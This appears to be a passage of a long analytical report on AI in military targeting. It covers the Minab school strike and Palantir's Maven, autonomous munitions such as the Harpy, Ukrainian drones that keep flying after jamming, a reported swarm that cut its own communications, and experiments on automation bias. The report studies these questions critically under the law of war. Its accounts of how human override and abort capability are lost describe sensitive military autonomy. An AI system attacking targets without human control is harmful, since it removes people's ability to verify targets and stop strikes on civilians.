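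It is unclear whether the commanders had the authority to bypass the warnings. An officer who can approve an attack can ordinarily accept some uncertainty about the target, but that authority does not necessarily let the officer waive the intelligence check that should come first, especially since American doctrine requires current target data. A commander allowed to dismiss a notice in a database might still have a duty to get the target checked.

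NATO doctrine requires each restriction on its restricted target list to specify who can lift it. No published account describes an equivalent rule for the American warnings. If the officers responsible for meeting the deadline could also waive the warnings, they could do so without the agreement of anyone whose main concern was accuracy.

### Who could have objected

An effective objection had to come from someone who doubted the target and could delay the strike until the doubt was resolved. The published accounts do not identify any such person.

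| Who | What they could have contributed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DIA analysts | Knowledge that the site had changed | The 2019 remarks never reached the planners |
| CENTCOM targeting officers | A comparison with current images | They reportedly relied on the old entry |
| Military lawyers | A request for newer intelligence | Just Security argues that legal review of the old entry would not have exposed the error |
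| Civilian-harm staff | A separate look at who used the building | None of them reviewed the site before launch |

CENTCOM's lawyers were in much the same position as the lawyers in NATO's validation process, whose opinions depend on the facts in the target folder. A naval building is a military objective, so a lawyer who accepted that description would have had no reason to object. A warning that the description was years old would have given the lawyer a reason to ask for more information. Nobody has reported whether the lawyers saw the warnings before commanders bypassed them.

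The DIA had the most relevant expertise, but it had recently learned that unwelcome findings could damage careers. In 2025 it assessed that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, which undermined President Donald Trump's public claims. According to Cohen, the assessment angered the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. There is no evidence that this silenced anyone before Minab, but it would give an analyst a reason to hesitate before challenging a target that senior commanders wanted.

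The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose main job was to protect civilians. Torpey reports that teams working on civilian harm shrank by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the department. CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one. The Intercept (2026) found that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up to improve this work, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year.

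A full team might still have missed the school. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, which is reasonable over several weeks of planning but unworkable in a day. They would also have needed the power to delay a strike, since commanders willing to set aside a database warning could also set aside an adviser's. Even so, these advisers were the people most likely to ask who used the building next to the base, and CENTCOM had only one left.

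### How much of the blame belongs to the software

In March 2026, officials mostly blamed people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI was wrong. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error that is common in wartime and sometimes devastating.

Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated this account. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told its reporters about preventable failures, including bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes.

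Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that the reason is unclear. These users seem to have trusted the absence of a warning rather than a recommendation, which is an unusual form of automation bias. It may be harder to notice, because a display without warnings looks the same whether or not the software has checked the records.

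Their expectation is hard to reconcile with the CNN report. If the databases contained warnings, Maven's users may not have seen them, or people further up the chain of command may have dismissed them. Both could have happened at different levels. Neither report explains whether the warnings appeared in Maven, which would help establish whether staff ignored them or were misled by a display that didn't show them.

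Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. This is a good defence against the claim that Maven caused the original error, because the false entry predated CENTCOM's use of the software in this war and a planner with a paper list could have copied it too.

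It is a weaker defence of the way the Pentagon used Maven. Just Security warns that such a system may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike package by giving it an unearned appearance of analytical confidence. A target that a modern system recommends for the first day looks as though someone has examined it. Maven could rank the site's military importance sensibly while everyone relied on a false premise about what the site was.

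The accounts from March and September are therefore closer than they first appear. People created the false entry, failed to update it and approved the strike. Their reliance on software probably made them less likely to find the mistake. Torpey also describes a different recent case, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a shipment of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. The false information at Minab came instead from an American database.

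Institutions may deserve more blame than either the software or the last person to approve the target. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Just Security likewise calls the problem systemic rather than individual. But spreading the blame this widely risks leaving nobody accountable for bypassing the warnings. Although a database can gradually become outdated through many people's neglect, particular commanders decided to proceed despite the warnings.

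Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He expects AI to speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks. In his experience, armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

Palantir has since added some checks to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule out the target, and that this has already caught some anomalies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts would also like automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any discrepancy.

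An automated comparison of this kind would very probably have flagged the school. But it would also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike, and it could miss civilian buildings that have no website or playground. It also would not have stopped commanders who were prepared to bypass existing alarms.

### Whether the attack broke the law

Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the Article 57 duty to verify targets, which it treats as customary law that binds the United States. The intelligence was years old, and CENTCOM could feasibly have checked it, because the target was a fixed building in a place that American sensors could observe and its conversion was visible in unclassified images.

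The reported warnings make the American position worse. An attacker with no reason to doubt a record can argue that further checks seemed unnecessary, but commanders who knew that the intelligence was out of date would have to show that checking it was impracticable, which is a stricter test than "expediency".

Just Security regards a failure to verify the target as a separate breach from the attack on a civilian building. For the attack itself, American practice allows for a reasonable mistake made in good faith. The dispute would then be about whether the mistake was reasonable, and officers had a well-known precedent to learn from. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

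The later missiles raise another legal issue, because a force must cancel or suspend an attack when a mistake becomes apparent. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. If the surviving teacher is right that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first, it was almost certainly already in flight, and there was practically no time to reassess. The relevant decision would then be the one to send several missiles at the building, made before the first explosion. A failure to reassess would be harder to excuse if the gap was longer, or if a third missile hit some time later.

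Lawyers disagree more sharply about whether anyone committed a war crime. Just Security argues that a mistake based on stale records falls well short of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians under the International Criminal Court's treaty. It describes dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

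Torpey reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces had known of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

Much depends on what the commanders knew. Just Security's analysis assumes that nobody in the chain appears to have known about the school, and it does not discuss the bypassed warnings. A warning that a record is old does not show that the commanders knew children were inside the building, but it could support a finding of recklessness if they understood that some of the old entries were likely to have become civilian sites. The unpublished investigation presumably contains the best evidence on that point, including interviews with those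 involved.

### The unpublished investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Trump nevertheless told reporters in March that he thought Iran had hit the school.

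The general submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. CENTCOM has held it since. An official defended the delay to Cohen, saying the failures needed further examination. But the command that approved the strike is now holding the report on it, which largely defeats the purpose of appointing an outsider.

The Pentagon also did not order the usual third stage of its battle damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the available intelligence on a strike, and it had still not begun in early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said the review could have run alongside the formal investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, because an independent body had to examine the agencies involved. Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM had restricted the interview material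 to a handful of people while strikes on Iran continued. The need for independence is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its own database, but not to keep officers who were still choosing targets from seeing what investigators had learned.

The remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center cannot investigate the strike either, officials told The Intercept. The commentary on the missing "civilian stop rule" points out that no rule required the Pentagon to pause its use of Maven or commission an independent audit after so many civilians died. In the middle of a war, pausing only the strikes on targets with out-of-date intelligence would have been much easier to justify than pausing the whole campaign, particularly after the preliminary finding.

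Congress has pressed for answers without success. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played in the strike. In July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that a mistake or old intelligence might have been responsible, but also said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

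### Early use of Maven in Somalia

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether Maven generally makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026, compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. The US military introduced Maven's computer vision there that month, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

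Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

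In Somalia, more frequent strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes can kill more civilians overall even if each strike becomes somewhat safer, so the greater precision that defenders of targeting software often promise would not necessarily reduce civilian deaths.

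The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the change. Shortly before Maven was introduced, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without new software. Airwars' figures are also minimum counts from a conflict in which many deaths may go unreported.

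The change in approval rules makes the software's effect especially hard to isolate, because more targets arrived just as the military removed some of the senior people who might have rejected them. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign under the new rules but without Maven, to separate the two effects.

Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the study, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a more modest claim than its title might suggest. The figures support that conclusion, but they are also compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

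Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's contribution is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's correct detection of a vehicle did not establish that the people inside were lawful targets.

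Such cases are rare because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, and its own staff may not know. After an earlier strike killed a person named Abdul-Rahman, CENTCOM told Airwars it had no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process, but added that it could not tell whether the strike was one of the 85 in which an official had said the military used AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that investigated the technology used to choose the target.

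## Munitions that find their own targets after launch

The cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had chosen, so an analyst could have checked the building before launch. That check is impossible with some munitions, because people choose a type of target and an area to search, and the weapon finds a match after launch.

Sari examines two Israeli weapons to work out how people and machines would share the duty to verify targets: the Harpy, which seeks out radars, and the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that he imagines in a more independent role than its standard one. In both cases, people still do much of the work in advance. Sari thinks it is unrealistic for now to expect a munition to run the whole targeting process, from discovery to validation, because it would need computing power and data approaching those of an intelligence centre. The most commonly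 cited example is the reported use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020, but he points out that the United Nations account does not establish that the drones developed or validated targets on board.

### The Harpy and hostile radars

The Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to the manufacturer's description, which Sari cites, people program the search area before launch. The weapon scans that area for radar signals and compares each one with a stored library of known air defence systems. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the radar and destroys it. It automatically breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

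The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, and its crew do not need to know where any radar is. A crew normally fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, at a particular radar that someone has already found, and the missile's seeker only improves the aim.

People complete the legal characterisation before launch. They decide that active hostile air defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals, and set how closely a detected signal must match it. After launch, the weapon gathers information by detecting transmissions, assesses its reliability by comparing them with the library, and confirms the individual target.

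Sari considers this a modest delegation for two reasons. The Harpy recognises a radar by the same hostile transmission that puts it in the target class, so the match applies the human decision fairly directly. The Harpy also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, which leaves little time for the target to change.

The automatic abort works when the target disappears, but it would not stop an attack on a radar that keeps transmitting while a bus full of civilians pulls up next to it. Stopping that attack would take a person who could see the bus and still had control of the munition, or a sensor that could detect the bus.

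### The SPICE-250 in standard use and in a hypothetical one

The SPICE-250 bomb has a camera and software. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says the software can learn before a strike what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot selects the target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. As the bomb approaches, it recognises that target by comparing the camera image with what the software has learned. A person may supervise this last stage.

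Rafael left its customers to decide whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else. In 2019 the company described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future upgrade. A force could therefore shift some of the choice of target from pilot to bomb by installing such an upgrade and changing its rules of engagement.

Sari goes further and imagines a force sending a weapon like the SPICE-250 to search an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled artillery, without knowing where any of them are. The weapon finds possible targets, classifies and ranks them, divides the attack among them, and tracks each chosen target until impact. The table compares this hypothetical use with the Harpy.

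| Element of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 in the hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply a library of signals; the weapon detects transmissions | People supply target profiles; the weapon searches by camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match; the weapon tests each signal | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each object's appearance |
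| Legal characterisation | People, for hostile radars | People, for each class of target |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which then tracks the target until impact |

The machine's part is much harder in the hypothetical, although the two columns look similar. An artillery piece is a military objective because it is a weapon, but the software recognises it by proxies such as its outline, some of which a tracked excavator might share. Lavender reportedly used phone habits as proxies in the same way. The weapon must also track the right object after identifying it, perhaps while several similar vehicles cross paths.

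How often such a weapon is wrong depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose a hypothetical weapon recognises 95% of artillery pieces and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for artillery. In an area with ten artillery pieces and ten civilian vehicles, it would mark an average of 9.5 artillery pieces and 0.2 civilian vehicles as targets, so about one match in fifty would be wrong. With 200 civilian vehicles, it would mark four on average, and about three matches in ten would be wrong. Nobody can therefore judge the weapon's reliability from a test score without knowing where a commander plans to use it.

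If a weapon kept learning after launch and adjusted its own target profiles or certainty threshold, it would begin to change the legal characterisation that people had approved, as Sari notes. Rafael describes learning "ahead of the strike", so this concern applies more to possible successors than to the documented weapon. The ICRC considers that machine-learning weapons whose behaviour changes unpredictably after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful.

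### Whether users can verify a target before they know which one it is

Sari's argument about timing depends on his view that the duty to verify applies to particular people or objects, not to categories. He supports this view with the wording of Article 57 ("the objectives to be attacked"), national manuals and court judgments, including the one in the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges in that case looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none.

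A person launching a Harpy has no particular radar to verify, so the individual target has to be confirmed after launch. If the weapon selects the target itself, the weapon also has to confirm it.

The ICRC reaches a different conclusion because it holds that the attack starts at activation, after which the weapon needs no further human input to select and strike targets. In its view, users must assess every strike that could follow, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. It compares activation to laying a mine, because a treaty on mines already applies several rules on attacks when someone lays one.

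This is more practical because the ICRC would also restrict where and against what people use these weapons. It wants to limit them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which remain military from one hour to the next. A hotel, by contrast, is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. In one ICRC example, a weapon that targets utility trucks requisitioned by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

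If a Harpy searches empty desert for an hour and the only transmitters there that match its library are hostile radars, people have made almost all the important decisions before launch, and the weapon selects only among lawful targets. Much more depends on each match when a weapon searches over a town or recognises vehicles by their appearance.

Sari is right that verification is incomplete at activation even in the desert, because something still has to establish that a given signal comes from a hostile radar. But the ICRC's advance assessment is still needed because it determines how much harm a wrong match could do and is the last opportunity to keep the weapon out of a place where wrong matches are likely. Commanders who skipped this assessment because the machine would check later would be making much the same mistake as the officers who relied on a later reviewer to catch Lavender's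 errors.

Sari traces the ICRC's view on timing to its premise that only people may make legal assessments. Events after launch still matter under that premise, because if the attack began at activation, the duty to cancel or suspend it applies throughout the flight. If a weapon's users cannot intervene in time, the ICRC wants the weapon to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose.

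### Why proportionality also arises after launch

Suppose a Harpy's search area contains two identical radars transmitting the same signal, one on a bare hill and the other beside a crowded clinic. Both are military objectives, but attacking the one beside the clinic could kill dozens of people. Whoever launches the weapon cannot make the final comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, because they do not know which radar it will find.

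The military advantage can vary too. Destroying a radar may be worth a great deal just before friendly aircraft pass within its range but little after they have landed. The ICRC accepts that a force sending loitering weapons against several radars as part of one attack on an air defence system can judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. This makes the advantage easier to estimate in advance, but the force still cannot tell from it who is standing near a particular radar.

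Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once a person or system has selected a specific target. This goes a little too far, because Article 57 also binds planners when they decide to launch an attack. A commander who knows that most radars in an area stand beside clinics can foresee civilian harm without knowing which radar the weapon will strike. It seems better to read the rule as requiring a provisional judgement before launch and a final one when the target is known. Sari agrees that late selection does not excuse planners from their obligations, and gives three ways to meet them.

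One option is to bring a person back into the attack after the weapon has found a target. The weapon would have to send back enough information for that person to judge the surroundings. A munition that only detects radar signals could send little useful information, so it might need a camera or help from another aircraft. The person would also need a working communications link and time to think, and a mobile target could escape in that time.

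The force could instead automate the assessment, which would keep the attack fast. The weapon would then have to estimate how many civilians an attack might harm and weigh that harm against the target's military value at that moment. Software might become good at the estimate, since counting people is partly a detection task. But the weighing is one of the hardest judgements in the law of war. It depends on context and values, and Sari finds near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot do it adequately.

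The remaining option is to make the weapon disengage whenever it detects that civilians or civilian objects might be harmed. The software can then be simpler, because it doesn't have to assess how much harm is too much. However, this would also rule out many lawful attacks. Avoiding all harm to civilian objects would be especially difficult, since nearly all inhabited places have a barn, a road or a power line. An enemy could exploit the rule by placing its radars near civilians, although doing so would be unlawful.

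The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent is stricter than disengagement, because it would keep the weapon out of populated places altogether. This restriction may matter little for a munition that hunts radars over the sea or desert. In a town, returning the decision to a person is the most attractive of the three responses because it preserves human judgement without ruling out every difficult target, but it works only while the communications link does.

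### Ukrainian drones that continue after losing their pilots

Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Jammers are often close to the most valuable targets, so a pilot can lose control in the last seconds of flight, and the drone then usually misses. Ukrainian developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot flies the drone close to a target and locks on to its image, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

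Locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Sari's timing problem does not arise either, since the crew can verify the individual target before they hand over control. However, they may not be able to reverse their decision afterward.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses, and jamming had defeated two earlier attacks. A Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, tried a third time with a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building.

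Lipa then flipped a switch to hand over control. The Bumblebee lost its link to the crew as it descended, but flew on and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had harmed any Russian soldiers.

At Borysivka, people performed all four elements of verification before the handover. Bober provided a second look, but he and Lipa were judging the same camera image, and the map was more useful for confirming the location than for showing who was inside. Another drone livestreamed the impact. If a civilian had appeared at the door during the descent, the crew might have seen them without being able to turn the Bumblebee away.

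Lipa could therefore reliably stop the attack only until he flipped the switch. A person assigned to veto attacks would have to be involved by then, because an objection ten seconds later might have no effect.

### When a pilot can still abort

In a demonstration by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, a test pilot overrode the software while the link was working. A New York Times reporter watched him lock an unarmed drone on to a moving car. The software steered the drone into a dive at the car, and the pilot took back control just before impact. He then repeated the attack and pulled away again.

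The test conditions were easy, with daylight, one slow car, and no power lines or branches in the way. The test showed that a pilot could override the software over a working link, but not that he could do so under jamming. Use under jamming is the main reason to buy the product. At one point, the system gave the pilot the option to lock on to the van he was sitting in. It could follow whatever he selected, but it did not check whether the selection was lawful.

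Judging by NORDA's figures, the period without control could become longer. The company says its guidance worked from 400 metres in early versions and from 2,000 metres by summer 2025. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour would take about 14 seconds to cover the shorter distance and 72 seconds for the longer one. Locking on from further away helps the drone get past jammers, but it gives people more time to walk into the target area after the pilot's last clear decision. A pilot could limit the risk by locking on as late as the jamming allows.

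If a drone continues after losing its link, nobody can abort the attack. But if it always breaks off, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, and it loses its main advantage over an ordinary drone. A drone that crashes instead may also endanger civilians, because it may still carry explosives. Continuing is easiest to justify against an isolated military vehicle that the crew has clearly identified, and much harder against a building that civilians might enter.

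A force may sometimes be able to avoid the choice. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable limits where the drone can fly, but if it is long enough, the pilot could still abort the attack. The ICRC's argument for choosing weapons that allow intervention would be a good reason to use a cable for an attack in an inhabited village, though it would not require one on every drone.

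### What the evidence from Ukraine supports

Strong evidence shows that drones can continue without a link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of one Ukrainian drone's video, which shows it locking on and flying on after it loses the signal. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade said his unit "simply could not" have hit a tank without the added guidance. Trench Art reports that the technology spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

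How well the technology performs is less certain. NORDA says it had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules to front-line units by the end of 2025, and a manufacturer's pamphlet credits the Bumblebee with more than 1,000 combat flights, but neither figure shows how often the weapons hit the correct target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. It also puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about one kilometre, with two kilometres possible only in the best conditions, so NORDA's 2,000 metres looks more like a maximum than a typical distance.

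Soldiers were more cautious than the manufacturers. Technicians, including a captain who brought new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, also described the AI in new drones as limited. Both assessments predate the wider use of longer-range drones in 2026, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems.

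A higher success rate also does not show that a drone attacked the right target. If the crew mistakenly locks on to a family's car, better guidance makes the drone more likely to kill the family.

### From holding a target to choosing one

Some newer drones can reportedly identify or select targets themselves, rather than only follow a locked image. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, long-range drones can switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said a drone called the Hornet could select its own target after entering Russian territory.

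If Barros is right, the Hornet is closer to Sari's hypothetical than to the Bumblebee, because it confirms the individual target itself. France 24 analysed 13 videos of Hornet strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres from the front. The footage is good evidence of the drone's range, but it cannot by itself show whether a pilot or the software chose each target.

With software from the company Swarmer, a person sets the target and a group of drones decides which of them attacks first and when, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*. An officer whose unit had used it more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest". The operator can know the individual target in advance but not the moment of attack, and so may have to keep watching for longer than a pilot with a single drone.

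In the most extreme reported case, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the report to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no such systems. If the account is accurate, the loss of override was planned rather than caused by enemy jamming. The people who approved the test would have had to make every human judgement about possible targets before the drones cut communications.

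Ukraine's interceptor drones, which attack incoming Russian drones, reportedly keep people more involved. Some can fly to an interception point and lock on by themselves, but an operator selects the target, orders the strike and can always cancel it, according to the Ukrainian account in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Cancelling depends on a radio link, which jamming could break. The link may be easier to maintain over Ukrainian territory than near a Russian jammer, but a demonstration under jamming would be stronger evidence that operators can always cancel.

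On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia killed without a human in the loop. The Insider reports, however, that operators directed the drone to that petrol station, and that it selected a target independently only in the last part of its flight.

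The drone's software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building on its way and exploded nearby. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) attributes this account to Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage, so the target choice is inferred from one side's investigation.

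Even if better steering had brought the drone to the object its software was meant to find, the strike could still have been unlawful. A propane tank at a petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, and recognising its shape does not show that it serves any military purpose. Unless the operators had separate evidence that this station was a military objective, they failed to verify the target before launch.

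## Experiments on whether people reject wrong machine advice

Incidents give a distorted picture of how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Investigators write reports when a crew shoots down an airliner or a missile hits a school, but hardly anyone writes one when an analyst discards a bad recommendation. Experimenters can avoid this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

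Researchers look for algorithm aversion as well as its opposite, automation bias. People show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Reviewers who distrust software will stop some mistaken attacks, but they may also dismiss its warnings about civilians.

### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

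The robot's answers were random, and its script included a warning that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with participants, they still reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their unaided answers had been right in 72.1% and 65.0% of rounds, so the robot was wrong in most of these disagreements. Accuracy in these rounds fell to 53.8% in the laboratory and to a below-chance 41.3% online.

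The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement carried no information. A reviewer could therefore become much more confident in a wrong target because the software happened to make the same mistake.

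Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Participants could check the robot's answer only against a fleeting memory, and they never learned who had been right, so some deference was reasonable. The experiment is more informative about someone like the Dutch red card holder at Hawija, who could not check what he was told, than about an analyst who can consult the raw intelligence.

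### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its visible features, within ten or seven seconds. Participants then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

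People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it measures the advice's influence rather than automation bias. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more deferential before further training made them less so. But the survey compared different people at one time, and the differences were modest.

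### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

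When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds when it was right.

Even the higher figures may understate how often people abandoned correct answers. Wrong advice sometimes matched a mistake the participant had already made, so they had no correct answer to abandon. Judging by the totals, the figures seem to include those rounds. Any understatement would be greater for the public, who got only 52% of their practice answers right, compared with 77% for the cadets.

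Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison cannot establish that. The cadets were all American, mostly men, and took the test three years after the public did. The statistical model adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and background in AI, but not for nationality or test date.

The cadets switched their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. Following a well-tested adviser more often is sensible if the description is accurate. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

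Better software can therefore lose part of its benefit if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 nominations and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, so ten wrong targets get through. If an improved tool is wrong only 20 times but reviewers relax and miss 40% of the errors, eight still get through. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a force should retest its reviewers whenever it upgrades its software.

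The aircraft experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Some Maven users may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike, when they expected the system to flag outdated records.

Kahn and colleagues' evidence on algorithm aversion is weak. Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answers. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of aversion, which is doubtful because Aegis gave its crew no identification to reject.

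### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) come much closer to real targeting. Researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants became less averse when the system explained its recommendations.

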